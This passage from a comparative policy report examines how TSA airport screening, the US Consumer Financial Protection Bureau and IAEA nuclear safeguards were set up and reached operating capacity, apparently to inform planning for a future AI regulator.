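Even those figures overstate TSA's progress, because airports had installed nearly 60 per cent of the working machines before the attacks. Manufacturers were due to deliver 114 new scanners by the end of June. By 21 July they had delivered 90, of which 29 were operating. One manufacturer had been making four or five a month and had to make about 138 a month to meet its September delivery date. Some machines had failed their factory tests. TSA needed another $427 million from Congress before it could order the remaining equipment.

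Many airport lobbies also had no room for the scanners, and building them into the baggage conveyors required major construction. Boston's airport expected this to cost $100 million, and Dallas/Fort Worth nearly $196 million. Boeing, which held the contract to install the equipment, had to inspect each airport before deciding which machines should go where. In September it had not yet started on 161 of the 429 airports.

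TSA could not get all the machines it needed in time, so it temporarily used trace machines at many airports. These were cheaper and fitted into existing lobbies, but needed far more people to run them, whom TSA had learned to hire quickly. Officials at Dallas/Fort Worth estimated that relying on trace machines would more than double the number of screeners needed, but cut the cost of equipment and building work to a quarter.

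Loy told the Senate committee that 30 to 35 airports would still miss the deadline, and asked for individual extensions. He opposed a general delay, though the House had included a one-year extension in its bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. The final law, signed on 25 November 2002, moved the deadline to 31 December 2003 in some cases, according to GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003).

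*Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2003) reports that TSA was screening about 90 per cent of checked baggage with explosives-detection equipment by the end of 2002. For the rest, the 2001 Act allowed hand searches, dogs or confirmation that the bag's owner was on the flight. TSA could therefore claim to be checking every bag well before it had the machines Congress wanted.

### What the speed cost

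The recruitment contract began in February 2002 with a ceiling of $104 million and ended at $741 million. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls Over the Screener Recruitment* (2005) traced much of the increase to changes TSA made after signing. Pearson, the contractor, had planned to use its existing assessment centres. Within a month, TSA told it to open about 150 temporary centres near the airports instead, without any apparent analysis of the cost. Pearson assessed more than nine times as many people as planned, in less than half the time.

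The contract paid Pearson for hours worked, so the government needed to supervise it closely. TSA didn't have enough staff for this, and many of its borrowed executives knew little about federal contracting. The Defense Contract Audit Agency later found $298 million of expenses without adequate documentation. The records were too poor for the auditors to judge whether the total was reasonable, though this doesn't prove the money was wasted. TSA settled the bill in December 2004 for $144 million less than Pearson had invoiced. In Topeka, Kansas, recruitment had cost as much as $143,432 per screener, according to Fox News's *Report TSA recruiting marked by uncontrolled spending*.

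Gale Rossides, one of the officials who ran the campaign, conceded that the average of about $10,000 per hire was high but blamed the deadline. With more time, for example, Pearson could have rented hotel space outside the peak season. The inspector general accepted that hiring more screeners would have raised the cost under any plan. But TSA had chosen to abandon the existing centres, partly because it doubted their capacity, and even in a rush it could have asked for an estimate first.

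Harold Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for TSA's budget, thought the agency had hired far too many people. At one small Connecticut airport, he said, each screener checked an average of one passenger every four hours. TSA replied that some recruits were still in training or waiting for equipment, and that numbers should level off. Rogers had a point about how screeners were distributed, since TSA officials later acknowledged to GAO that their first staffing decisions had left imbalances between airports.

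The unfinished background checks were more serious because they affected security directly. TSA planned four checks on each screener and intended to complete two before training began: a fingerprint check against federal criminal records and a search by a private company that included terrorist watchlists. But it could not keep up, and in the files the inspector general sampled, about two-thirds of screeners had started work before TSA evaluated their fingerprint results.

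At the end of May 2003, TSA employed 53,505 screeners. It had not finished the fingerprint check for 1,015 of them, or a longer federal inquiry for 35,480. Part of the reason was that Pearson had never sent the federal investigators the original forms for over 20,000 screeners. TSA found those forms in February, when it collected more than 500 boxes of papers from the company.

TSA later fired 85 screeners who had started work without the required checks and turned out to be convicted felons, according to the Associated Press's *Official cites lax security in hiring of screeners*. TSA also dismissed people it should have kept, and it reinstated 129 of the 309 screeners who challenged their dismissals between about March and July 2003. It had largely cleared the backlog by October 2003. In TSA's favour, the standard it was failing to meet was stricter than the FAA's earlier rules, which had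 required only the fingerprint check.

### Whether the screeners found weapons

For decades, FAA agents had run covert tests in which someone tries to carry a hidden weapon or dummy bomb past the screeners. Private screeners missed 13 per cent of the test objects in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987, and they did worse in the late 1990s as the tests became more realistic. In tests that TSA ran in 2002, screeners at 32 of the largest airports missed fake weapons almost a quarter of the time. Contractors were still doing most of the screening, so that result reflects the old workforce more than the new one.

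The government has kept the corresponding rates for federal screeners secret, but GAO's 2003 review describes how TSA's internal affairs office tested them. The office ran fewer tests than the FAA had, but used methods closer to those a terrorist might try. Its staff designed the tests so that screeners would probably fail, to expose weaknesses, and then showed the screeners what they had missed. TSA therefore called the results a "snapshot" and refused to treat them as a measure of performance.

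That is a fair objection to comparing the results with those from 1987, but TSA had almost no other evidence. The FAA had used software that projected images of weapons onto X-ray screens and recorded whether screeners noticed them. GAO found that the software went out of use immediately after the September 2001 attacks and that TSA was only beginning to restore it two years later. GAO also found that TSA had not begun the annual proficiency reviews the Act required and had not fully developed refresher training.

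Between July and November 2003, the DHS inspector general ran a broader test in which undercover testers tried to get weapons and explosives past passenger and baggage screening at hundreds of airports. They found widespread problems, according to Government Executive's *Covert tests reveal airport screening failures* (2004), though the inspector general also credited TSA with working on improvements. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Passenger and Baggage Screening Procedures At Domestic Airports* (2004) is a short public summary of a classified report. GAO had already told Congress in February 2004 that covert tests by GAO, the inspector general and TSA all showed continuing weaknesses.

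TSA's newness can't explain all of its poor results in checkpoint tests. The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2015, when the agency was almost 14 years old, looking at both the screeners and the software that helped them identify threats. Roth (2016), then inspector general, called the results "troubling and disappointing", although he said that TSA had responded far more seriously than to earlier tests.

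The Act created a pilot programme in which five airports, including San Francisco and Kansas City, kept private screeners under TSA supervision. This made it possible to test whether federal screeners were better than private ones, but in September 2003, ten months after the pilot began, TSA had not decided how to compare them. It had also initially required the private firms to follow all the federal procedures, which left them little room to show whether another approach worked better.

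Other evidence favours the federal workforce but is indirect. Only 15 per cent of the old contract screeners passed TSA's assessment, Rossides said, and turnover in the federal workforce's first months was 10 per cent. TSA had probably recruited more capable people who stayed longer, but the public results don't establish whether they caught more weapons.

### The four milestones

| Milestone | Event | Time from signature, 19 November 2001 |
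|---|---|---|
| Legal start | TSA takes over aviation security, 17 February 2002 | 90 days |
| First core act | Federal screeners start work at Baltimore/Washington airport, 30 April 2002 | About 5½ months |
| Full workload | Passenger screening at all 429 airports, 19 November 2002 | 12 months |
| | Machine screening of all checked baggage, some time after December 2002 | More than 13 months |
| Independent verdict | Inspector general's covert tests, published September 2004: unsatisfactory | 34 months |

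The 12-month figure is the most likely to mislead. TSA had people at every checkpoint by then, but it did not complete most of the background checks until October 2003, more than 22 months after the Act was signed. The figure also covers only airports, although the Act made TSA responsible for security in every form of transport. In July 2002, TSA had not yet taken full responsibility for railways, ports or pipelines.

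The verdict could be dated to November 2003, after 24 months, when the inspector general's testers had finished and only the report remained to be produced. GAO published its review after 22 months, but it was preliminary and found mainly that TSA had too little information to judge its own screeners.

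## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2010 to 2014

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces federal rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. It had a year between the signing of its law and its opening, while TSA had 90 days before it took over airport security. President Barack Obama signed the CFPB's law, the Dodd-Frank Act, on 21 July 2010. Congress held back most of the bureau's powers during the first year so that the bureau could hire and plan before it had to regulate anyone. The bureau opened on time, but two years later it was still struggling to finish its examinations of lenders.

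### A planned gap between creation and powers

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the work of protecting borrowers, and all of them had other duties. The Act moved most of this work to the bureau on a single day, the designated transfer date. Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury secretary had 60 days to choose a date between 180 days and 12 months after signature. He could extend the 12-month limit to 18 months only if he explained to Congress in writing why an orderly start was not feasible sooner and how he would use the extra time.

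Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, chose 21 July 2011 as the date when other agencies' staff and functions would move to the CFPB. He argued in his official notice, *Designated Transfer Date* (2010), that the bureau needed a reasonable period to build its organisation first. He was especially concerned about payday lenders, mortgage companies, debt collectors and other non-bank firms that lend or handle debts. No federal agency had ever supervised these firms, so the bureau had no existing programme to take over. In a later post, *September 2010*, the bureau called the date an "ambitious deadline", although it was the latest one Geithner could choose without going back to Congress.

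The old agencies kept supervising banks during the gap, so banks never went without a regulator. Under the Act, consumer rules that other agencies had proposed but not completed by the transfer date became the bureau's own proposals.

### The year of preparation

The Treasury began preparing before the law passed, commissioning a study in May 2010 of how earlier federal agencies had started up or merged. After Obama signed the Act, Treasury officials ran the new bureau, and Elizabeth Warren led the work from 20 September 2010 as a special adviser to Geithner.

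Recruitment started slowly because the bureau needed its own payroll and hiring system before it could take on examiners and other specialists. The Act also required it to match Federal Reserve Board pay, so it had to design a new pay scale. The payroll and hiring system was working by February 2011, nearly seven months after the Act was signed, according to the bureau's account in GAO's *Financial Audit* (2011). The bureau had 58 employees in the autumn of 2010, 128 at the end of March 2011 and 214 at the end of June, three weeks before it took over powers from other regulators.

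*Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011), by the Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General, found that by 17 June the bureau had filled 19 of its 35 assistant-director posts and four of the six posts above them. It still had no head for the division that would supervise banks or for its complaint centre.

By 30 June the bureau had offered transfers to 349 employees of other agencies, and 172 had accepted. By the end of September 232 had moved, according to the CFPB's *Growing our Human Capital* (2012). They made up 35 per cent of a workforce that had tripled in three months to 663. The bureau inherited a smaller share of its early staff than the NRC did, but a larger share than the TSA did.

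The Bureau relied on other agencies for much of what it had not yet built. The Treasury supplied its email and accounting. The Bureau planned to keep its examination records in a database from the Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator being closed down under the same Act that created the Bureau. New examiners were to have two weeks of orientation and two weeks of training on sample cases. The examiners' handbook was nearly finished on 1 July.

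The inspectors general judged the plans appropriate but warned that success would depend partly on carrying them out. They could say little more because the bureau had not begun to regulate. In May 2011 the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury's Authority to Exercise the Powers* noted that the bureau had not proposed a rule, concluded an enforcement case or tried to supervise a company.

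### Money from the Federal Reserve

Most new federal agencies have to wait for Congress to appropriate money, but the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to fund the bureau from its own earnings, up to an annual limit. The Treasury first asked for money on 11 August 2010, three weeks after the act was signed, according to Thorson and Coleman (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board. That request was for $18.4 million, and by late June 2011 the total had passed $135 million.

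The CFPB's *Financial Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2014) gives the later growth, by fiscal years ending on 30 September:

| Fiscal year | Employees at year end | Requested from the Federal Reserve | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 663 | $162 million | $498 million |
| 2012 | 970 | $343 million | $548 million |
| 2013 | 1,335 | $518 million | $598 million |
| 2014 | 1,443 | $534 million | $608 million |

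The bureau asked for about a third of the available money in its first full year and never reached the limit, so a shortage of funds doesn't explain its pace. Recruitment is the likelier constraint. In July 2011 the bureau planned to have more than 1,200 employees by the end of 2012, but it had 1,014 early that November. Staff were also its largest expense. They accounted for about $134 million of the $300 million it committed in fiscal 2012, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Spent $300 Million in FY12* (2013).

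In September 2014, more than four years after the law creating it was signed, the bureau reported that it still had too few staff to carry out its legal duties. Later cutbacks reduced the capacity it had built.

### The missing director

The Act put a single director in charge, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Obama did not nominate anyone until 18 July 2011, three days before the transfer date, when he chose Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio.

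Senate Republicans refused to confirm any director until Congress changed the bureau's structure. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Selected Legislation in the 113th Congress* explains that critics objected to having a director instead of a board, and to funding the bureau outside the normal budget process. Supporters replied that this independence protected technical decisions from political pressure. The funding that let the bureau start early therefore also helped provoke the opposition that left it without a director.

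Until the bureau had a director, the Treasury secretary could use only some of its powers. The Congressional Research Service thought the Act let him use the powers transferred from other agencies but not the new ones, though it called this reading "not beyond debate".

| Available on 21 July 2011 | Waited for a director |
|---|---|
| Writing rules under 18 existing consumer laws | Supervising payday lenders, mortgage brokers and other non-banks |
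| Examining banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets | Using the Act's new powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |
| Enforcing consumer law against those banks and credit unions | Requiring new disclosures under the Act's own provisions |

On 4 January 2012 Obama appointed Cordray without a Senate vote, using the president's power to fill posts while the Senate is in recess. The CFPB launched its non-bank programme the next day, nearly 17½ months after Obama signed the law that created the bureau. Congress had allowed at most 18 months for the transfer of powers to the bureau.

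The vacancy may have delayed non-bank examinations by less than the five and a half months between those dates. The bureau did not release its examination manual, which covered both banks and non-banks, until October 2011. It was also training the same examiners for both, so those it had hired could work on banks while the post was vacant. Even with a director in July, it would probably have examined few non-banks before the autumn.

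The appointment carried a legal risk. Republicans argued that the Senate had not really been in recess, because it was holding brief formal sessions. The bureau went ahead as if the appointment were valid, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New CFPB Director's First Act* noted at the time. The objection proved serious in 2014, when the Supreme Court ruled that three appointments Obama had made to another agency on the same day were invalid.

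By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, on 16 July 2013. The bureau dates its full authority from January 2012, so confirmation gave it no new powers, but it removed the doubt about whether Cordray could lawfully use the existing ones from then on. For the previous 18 months, companies had been under a supervisor whose authority they could plausibly challenge in court.

### When each function began

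Complaint handling was among the first functions to start, because the bureau limited the types of complaints it accepted. On 21 July 2011 it began taking complaints about credit cards only, and referred people with other problems to the older regulators. By January 2012 it was also taking mortgage complaints, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Early Agenda of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Volume then grew from 144,000 complaints to 240,600 in fiscal 2014, according to FinTech Futures' *CFPB Expands Employees, Budget in FY 2014* (2014).

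Bank supervision also formally began on the transfer date, when the bureau wrote to the chief executives of the banks it would oversee. Its records show one examination that had been open for more than 90 days at the end of 2011, so examiners had probably begun work by early October. Banks waited much longer for written findings. *The CFPB Can Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Its Supervisory Activities* (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2014) starts its count of completed reports and letters in May 2012, ten months after the transfer date and about 22 months after the law was signed.

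The bureau could not supervise non-banks until Cordray became director, and it then expanded this supervision one market at a time. The Act let it supervise mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders of any size. In most other markets it could supervise only the "larger participants", which it first had to define by rule. It asked for comments on the definitions in June 2011, before it had the power to act, and faced a legal deadline of July 2012 for the first rule. In fiscal 2014 it added large companies that collect student loan payments. By July 2013 it had sent 19 reports or letters to non-banks, compared with 63 to banks and credit unions.

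The bureau took its first public enforcement action in July 2012, against the credit card company Capital One, two years after the law creating the bureau was signed. It took nine public enforcement actions that year, three of which grew out of examinations. Enforcement expanded faster than supervision. In fiscal 2014 the bureau counted almost $4 billion in penalties and relief for consumers, most of it from a case against two companies that collected mortgage payments and from cases against credit card companies.

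Mortgage rules took longest, even though the bureau started from an existing draft. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve proposed requiring lenders to make a reasonable estimate of whether a borrower could repay. The bureau took over the draft in July 2011 and issued the final rule in January 2013. The rule took effect in January 2014, 33 months after the proposal and almost 42 months after the Act.

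A simpler mortgage disclosure form followed a similar course. Laws from 1968 and 1974 each required a separate form, and in May 2011 the bureau began testing a combined version with borrowers and lenders. It issued the rule in the autumn of 2013. The bureau aimed to finish each rule within nine months of the last public comments, and did so for 78 per cent of the rules it wrote alone in fiscal 2013. This measure excludes the earlier drafting and testing, and the time lenders need afterwards to change their systems.

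### Late reports and inexperienced examiners

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General credited the bureau with "significant progress" in building a national supervision programme in little more than two years. It also found that the programme was slow and that most examiners were not fully qualified. The auditors mainly used data up to July 2013.

The bureau set itself time limits in June 2012. Regional offices had 30 days after examiners finished their fieldwork to send a draft to headquarters, which then had another 30 days to approve it. Regional offices missed their limit for 59 per cent of drafts, and headquarters missed its limit for 54 of the 60 drafts it had approved. After approval, 78 per cent of drafts went out for comment within the required five days, either to the company or to its main banking regulator.

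The number of examinations open for more than 90 days rose from one at the end of 2011 to 98 in mid-2013. This figure makes the delays look somewhat worse than they were, because the 90 days were counted from the start of planning, while the bureau's limits allowed up to 110 days after fieldwork for a full report on a bank. Fourteen of the 98 were also introductory reviews that would not produce a report. But several examinations had been open for more than a year, and a company might not correct the problems until it received the final findings.

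Officials told the auditors that the first federal examinations of non-banks raised new legal questions whose answers would set precedents, so managers had put consistency ahead of speed. Some officials called the time limits "aspirational", and two thought they were unrealistic.

The first explanation is persuasive, and a new AI regulator would have the same problem with its early decisions. The appeal to consistency is weaker. Examiners rated companies from 1 to 5 using definitions shared by all the federal bank regulators, and the bureau's manual forbade editing them. The auditors sampled four reports containing ratings, one from each region, and found altered wording in two. The standard definition of one rating referred to no evidence of discrimination, but both reports limited this to "overt" discrimination. The second team had copied the phrase from the first team's report, and headquarters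 had missed it both times.

The shortage of experienced examiners was harder to fix. Bank regulators "commission" examiners (certify them as fully qualified) after courses, tests and supervised work, which typically take three to five years at the Federal Reserve's regional banks. The bureau was two years old, so it could hardly have trained many people to that standard itself.

In October 2013 the bureau had 108 commissioned examiners, about a third of its examiners. Other regulators had already commissioned 88 of them. The other 20 had qualified through an interim programme that relied on a supervisor's recommendation, though the auditors thought those decisions appropriate. In June, 55 per cent of the bureau's examiners had been below the minimum grade for a commission. A senior official said that inexperienced examiners made up about a third of the staff at other regulators. Training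 inexperienced examiners on the job slowed the bureau's examinations and tied up colleagues who could have done the work faster.

The bureau also lacked the records it needed to plan better. It did not track how many hours examiners spent on each examination, and its four regions scheduled staff in different ways. Employees sometimes entered dates in its database more than 200 days late, and in 109 cases they entered a date before the event happened.

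Steve Antonakes, the bureau's deputy director, accepted all 12 of the auditors' recommendations. He said the number of unfinished reports had fallen substantially since July 2013, but part of the drop came from a change in counting, because in December 2013 the bureau stopped including examinations still in fieldwork. He also promised a complete commissioning programme by the end of 2014. Headquarters had begun testing a system that let regions issue low-risk findings without its review. In November 2014 the inspector general still listed unissued reports among the bureau's main management problems, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Faces Major Management Challenges, Inspector General Says* (2014).

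The bureau's financial audit results, by contrast, got worse. In November 2011 GAO approved its first full set of accounts and found its financial controls effective. Three years later, GAO's *Financial Audit* for fiscal 2014 again approved the accounts but found the controls ineffective, because of serious weaknesses in how the bureau recorded the bills it owed. The bureau was by then much larger and spending far more, so the early pass had been a poor guide to how it would cope with growth.

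### The four milestones

| Milestone | Event | Time from signature, 21 July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | The bureau receives other agencies' powers, 21 July 2011 | 12 months |
| | Cordray's appointment opens the way to non-bank supervision, 4 January 2012 | 17½ months |
| First core act | First bank examination, probably by early October 2011 | Under 15 months |
| | First public enforcement action, July 2012 | 24 months |
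| Full workload | Not reached by 30 September 2014 | More than 50 months |
| Independent verdict | Inspector general's report on supervision, 27 March 2014: mixed | 44 months |

The entry for full workload rests partly on the bureau's own statement that it was short of staff in September 2014. The bureau's output gives the entry some support. It aimed to examine 120 to 160 combinations of company and product a year, such as one bank's mortgages, but in the 15 months to July 2013 it issued 82 reports and letters, or about 66 a year. Some examinations ended without a written report, so the two measures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is wide.

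Two earlier audits, both favourable, did not test whether the bureau could supervise a lender. One reviewed its plans at 12 months, and in the other GAO approved its accounts at 16 months. The date of the later verdict is therefore the right one to compare with the NRC's 63 months and TSA's 34.

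## International nuclear safeguards after the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needed a separate agreement with each country before it could start inspections there under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whereas the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needed one appointment before it could use all its powers. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force 20 months later, on 5 March 1970. It required every member without nuclear weapons to put all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, but some of the countries with the most to inspect took more than seven years to conclude their agreements.

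### An agency that already had inspectors

The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. In 1958 India proposed that the agency not set up a safeguards division for the time being, and the Soviet Union supported the idea. The agency's governing board voted the proposal down. Grumm, who later ran the department, writes in *IAEA safeguards* that in 1959 the new division still had only five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors and nothing to inspect.

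Progress was faster after 1963, when the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. In *History of the IAEA*, the agency's own account, Fischer attributes the change mainly to Soviet worries about West Germany's nuclear programme. By June 1970 the board had approved agreements with 32 states covering 82 installations, of which 68 were research reactors.

Those agreements generally covered particular items, such as a reactor or a shipment of fuel that a country had imported on condition that it used them peacefully. The country could lawfully keep other nuclear material outside the system. Under the NPT, inspectors had to account for all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful programme as it moved between plants. The agency had only one earlier agreement that broad, with Mexico, which had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities in 1968 under a Latin American treaty.

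The NPT had no preparatory commission, but the agency did some of the work of one while states were ratifying. Between 1967 and 1969 it hired experts to study how to safeguard a country with an advanced nuclear industry. In 1969 it set up a second safeguards division for research and development and held its first training course for inspectors. Its staff also drafted a sample agreement and held a practice negotiation with Finland, which was keen to sign early. The agency began negotiating with its member states as a group only after the treaty entered into force.

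### The Safeguards Committee

On 6 April 1970 the agency's board set up a Safeguards Committee, open to all member states, to advise on what each country's agreement should contain. Forty-eight states took part in the committee, which first met on 12 June and finished on 10 March 1971, after 82 meetings.

The committee's members disagreed mainly about how much inspectors would be allowed to see. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted wide access. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose commercial secrets, while competitors in nuclear-armed countries escaped inspection. In *Safeguards*, a set of accounts by five participants, West Germany's representative, Ungerer, compared the committee's task to squaring a circle. West Germany was one of the countries that had signed the treaty but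 would not ratify it without a satisfactory agreement.

West Germany belonged to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which had its own inspectors. The Euratom delegations won an important limit on access. IAEA inspectors on routine inspections would go only to "strategic points" in declared plants, which the agency and the state would agree in advance. In return, Euratom and Japan accepted that inspectors could take their own measurements instead of relying on a government's figures. The agency could also ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed the state's consent unless its board decided that the inspection was urgent and essential.

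The result was a 116-paragraph model agreement, usually called INFCIRC/153 (Information Circular 153). The board approved it in 1971 and the agency published it in June 1972, according to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016).

The committee finished in nine months, which was quick for a text that had to satisfy both superpowers and most of the world's nuclear industry, partly by postponing difficult details. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another of the five participants, wrote that delegates did not always share the same understanding of what they had agreed, partly because the technical experts had run out of time. He wondered whether longer discussion would have changed the rules on how often to inspect. The agency and each government later had to settle much of the practical detail in a separate document for every plant, called a facility attachment.

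### Waiting for governments to sign

Under the treaty, states that had ratified by 5 March 1970 had 180 days, until 1 September, to start negotiating their national agreements and another 18 months to finish. The first deadline passed six months before the committee finished the model for these agreements.

Governments that wanted a safeguards agreement moved fairly quickly. By the end of June 1971, the International Atomic Energy Agency was negotiating 29 agreements. Finland's was the first to enter into force, about two years after the treaty did, according to *Case Study*, von Knebel's account of safeguards written to draw lessons for AI. But many countries that ratified the treaty early had little nuclear industry.

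The deadlines put no pressure on states that had not ratified, and five Euratom members and Japan refused to ratify until they knew exactly what they would have to accept. The Euratom governments had told their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the safeguards itself and the IAEA make only spot checks. The IAEA's team did not know about these instructions when the talks began, and found the proposal unacceptable. In the end each organisation kept its own inspections, under a protocol meant to avoid duplication, and Euratom's inspectors spent more days at each plant than the IAEA's.

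Euratom, its non-nuclear-weapon member states and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed their safeguards agreement on 5 April 1973, but it did not enter into force until 21 February 1977, almost seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Five of the member states ratified the treaty only in May 1975, and some then had to pass laws before foreign inspectors could enter their plants. Disputes over the facility attachments, which set out the inspection arrangements for each plant, continued until March 1979 for important plants.

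Japan insisted on terms as good as Euratom's and got them on condition that it build a national inspection system as effective and independent as Euratom's. Its agreement entered into force on 2 December 1977. According to Fischer, the purpose of the special arrangements was to get West Germany and Japan into the treaty, and the official technical reasons for them were "a convenient fiction".

The delay left a large gap in the IAEA's work. Its annual report for 1975 lists reactors and fuel plants from Argentina to Yugoslavia, but omits those that the Euratom agreement would later cover. Five years after the treaty took effect, the agency still had no role under the treaty in West Germany, whose nuclear programme had most concerned the Soviet Union.

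### Growth of the inspectorate

Grumm gives figures for three years, with spending in the dollars of the time:

| | 1970 | 1980 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards staff | 70 | 270 | About 440 |
| Inspectors among them | 40 | 120 | 190 |
| Main facilities under safeguards | About 84 | 410 | 485 |
| Smaller locations | 78 | 307 | 414 |
| Plutonium under safeguards | About 1 tonne | About 80 tonnes | 158 tonnes |
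| Safeguards spending | About $1 million | $18 million | $38 million |
| Share of the agency's spending | About 10% | About 24% | 35% |

During the 1970s the number of inspectors tripled, but the number of main facilities rose almost fivefold, so each inspector had about two facilities to cover in 1970 and more than three in 1980. The new facilities were also harder to inspect. They included plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, where material moves through pipes and tanks and inspectors can't simply count fuel rods. Each inspector also carried out more inspections, about four in 1970 and about eleven in 1986, as the total rose from 172 to 2,050.

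The worst staff shortage came when the Euratom countries and Japan joined. Grumm writes that for a while the agency could not recruit and train people fast enough for the extra work. It had known since April 1973 that the Euratom plants would probably come under its safeguards, so lack of warning can't fully explain the shortage.

Limited funding was probably one reason nuclear safeguards took time to reach operating capacity. In 1975 safeguards received $4.8 million, about 16 per cent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's original budget. Many developing countries wanted the agency to spend its money on technical assistance, and in 1971 its members had agreed a formula that protected the poorer ones from rising safeguards costs. Finley (1981), a US auditor, told the Senate in *The Implementation of International Nuclear Safeguards* that 74 of the 110 members were together paying less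 than 2 per cent of safeguards costs by 1981. Any increase therefore fell on a small group of governments.

Any state could refuse inspectors, so the agency could not count on sending every inspector it hired to every country. Finley reported that some states were rejecting whole categories of inspectors on political, linguistic or nationalistic grounds. Other states retaliated, which distorted recruitment and the assignment of inspectors to countries.

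Grumm, who generally defended the agency's record, wrote in 1987 that budget limits had stopped the inspectorate's growth "before it could reach the capacity deemed necessary". This was 17 years after the treaty entered into force. Fewer new plants came under safeguards in the 1980s, which might otherwise have let the inspectorate catch up.

### Tools the agency had to invent

Inspectors needed a way to tell whether material was missing. The experts of the late 1960s proposed dividing each nuclear site into "material balance areas" and treating each one like a bank account. At the end of a period, the operator takes stock and calculates:

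**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Inspectors check the records and measure the material themselves. The records and measurements rarely match exactly, because no measurement is perfect and some material stays behind in equipment, so inspectors also need to know how large a discrepancy matters.

INFCIRC/153 did not tell them. Its stated objective was the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but it gave no figure for either term. The agency formed a Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation in 1975, which helped to supply the numbers. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, define a significant quantity as an amount from which one could not rule out the production of a nuclear weapon. The targets were:

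| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The time limits reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a form usable in a weapon. Grumm says agreeing on the targets took several years because governments wanted inspectors to detect more than was possible in practice.

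Nuclear material is hard to account for precisely enough at large plants. In 1967 the agency tested its methods at a plant in New York State that reprocessed spent fuel, and less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for. At a plant handling 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 0.3 per cent would be 15 kilograms, nearly two significant quantities. Carlson and colleagues say experts expected accounting alone to miss the loss of one significant quantity over a year at the largest reprocessing plants.

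The agency therefore needed other checks. Inspectors put seals on containers and stores so that they could tell at the next visit whether anyone had opened them. They also installed tamper-resistant cameras to record activity at important points between visits. Commercial equipment was inadequate for much of this work, so the agency and a few member states had to develop their own. By 1980 inspectors were routinely using paired cameras and simple closed-circuit television, but better instruments for measuring plutonium and uranium were ready only for field trials. By 1986 the agency had more than 325 automatic camera systems in use, and it checked over 10,000 used seals at its headquarters that year.

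Record-keeping also changed. In 1970 inspectors summarised their work in a fairly simple report. *IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens, 2010), a reprint of a 1990 article by another former head of the department, describes how standard forms designed for computers replaced much of the written narrative. The agency developed its first data system between 1971 and 1975. By the end of 1979 the system had processed about a million entries and could no longer handle the volume, so staff had to build a larger one while states and inspectors kept sending in data.

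Foreign help was slow to reach inspectors. The United States spent about $23 million on a special assistance programme for safeguards between fiscal 1977 and 1981. The programme improved training and data processing, but Finley found that most of the resulting equipment was still being tested and that inspectors did not use it routinely. GAO's *New and Better Equipment Being Made Available for International Nuclear Safeguards* (1984) counted 21 types of equipment developed under the programme, 15 of them in at least some use. GAO could not say whether the equipment was adequate, because neither the United States nor the agency had criteria for judging it.

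### Early assessments

GAO published its first audit of the IAEA's safeguards in July 1975. Fasick (1976), who summarised it for the Senate, said that their real effectiveness "is not known". The agency had never announced a diversion, but its inspectors could have missed one. Member states had little way to check, because the agency kept inspection results confidential to protect commercial information. American and IAEA officials generally conceded that a country could get around safeguards if it accepted the cost and the risk of detection.

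The agency began reporting more fully to its members in the second half of the 1970s. Its new advisory group designed an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which described the results of inspections and the problems inspectors met. Only governments and agency staff were supposed to read it, but critics often obtained copies and quoted the unfavourable parts.

At first the agency had no standard method for rating its own work. By the early 1980s it had developed one, based on whether the inspections at each facility could have detected the loss of one significant quantity in time. This standard was much harder to meet than finding no evidence of diversion, since inspectors would find none at a plant they never visited.

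The agency did well on the easier test, reporting no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material. The evidence available to outsiders on its ability to detect diversion was poor. Finley testified in December 1981 that in many cases inspectors could not adequately verify quantities, that a substantial amount of material was in a form they could not measure, and that cameras and seals were not reliable enough. The chance of prompt detection needed to increase in many cases. Efforts since 1975 had not kept up with the growing workload, so the agency still had "the same basic problems".

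GAO worked for the US Congress and did not have access to all of the IAEA's information. But its account of the staff shortage agrees with Grumm's, and he had little reason to exaggerate. Both describe an inspectorate that could do useful work at many plants but had not reached operating capacity more than a decade after the treaty took effect.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

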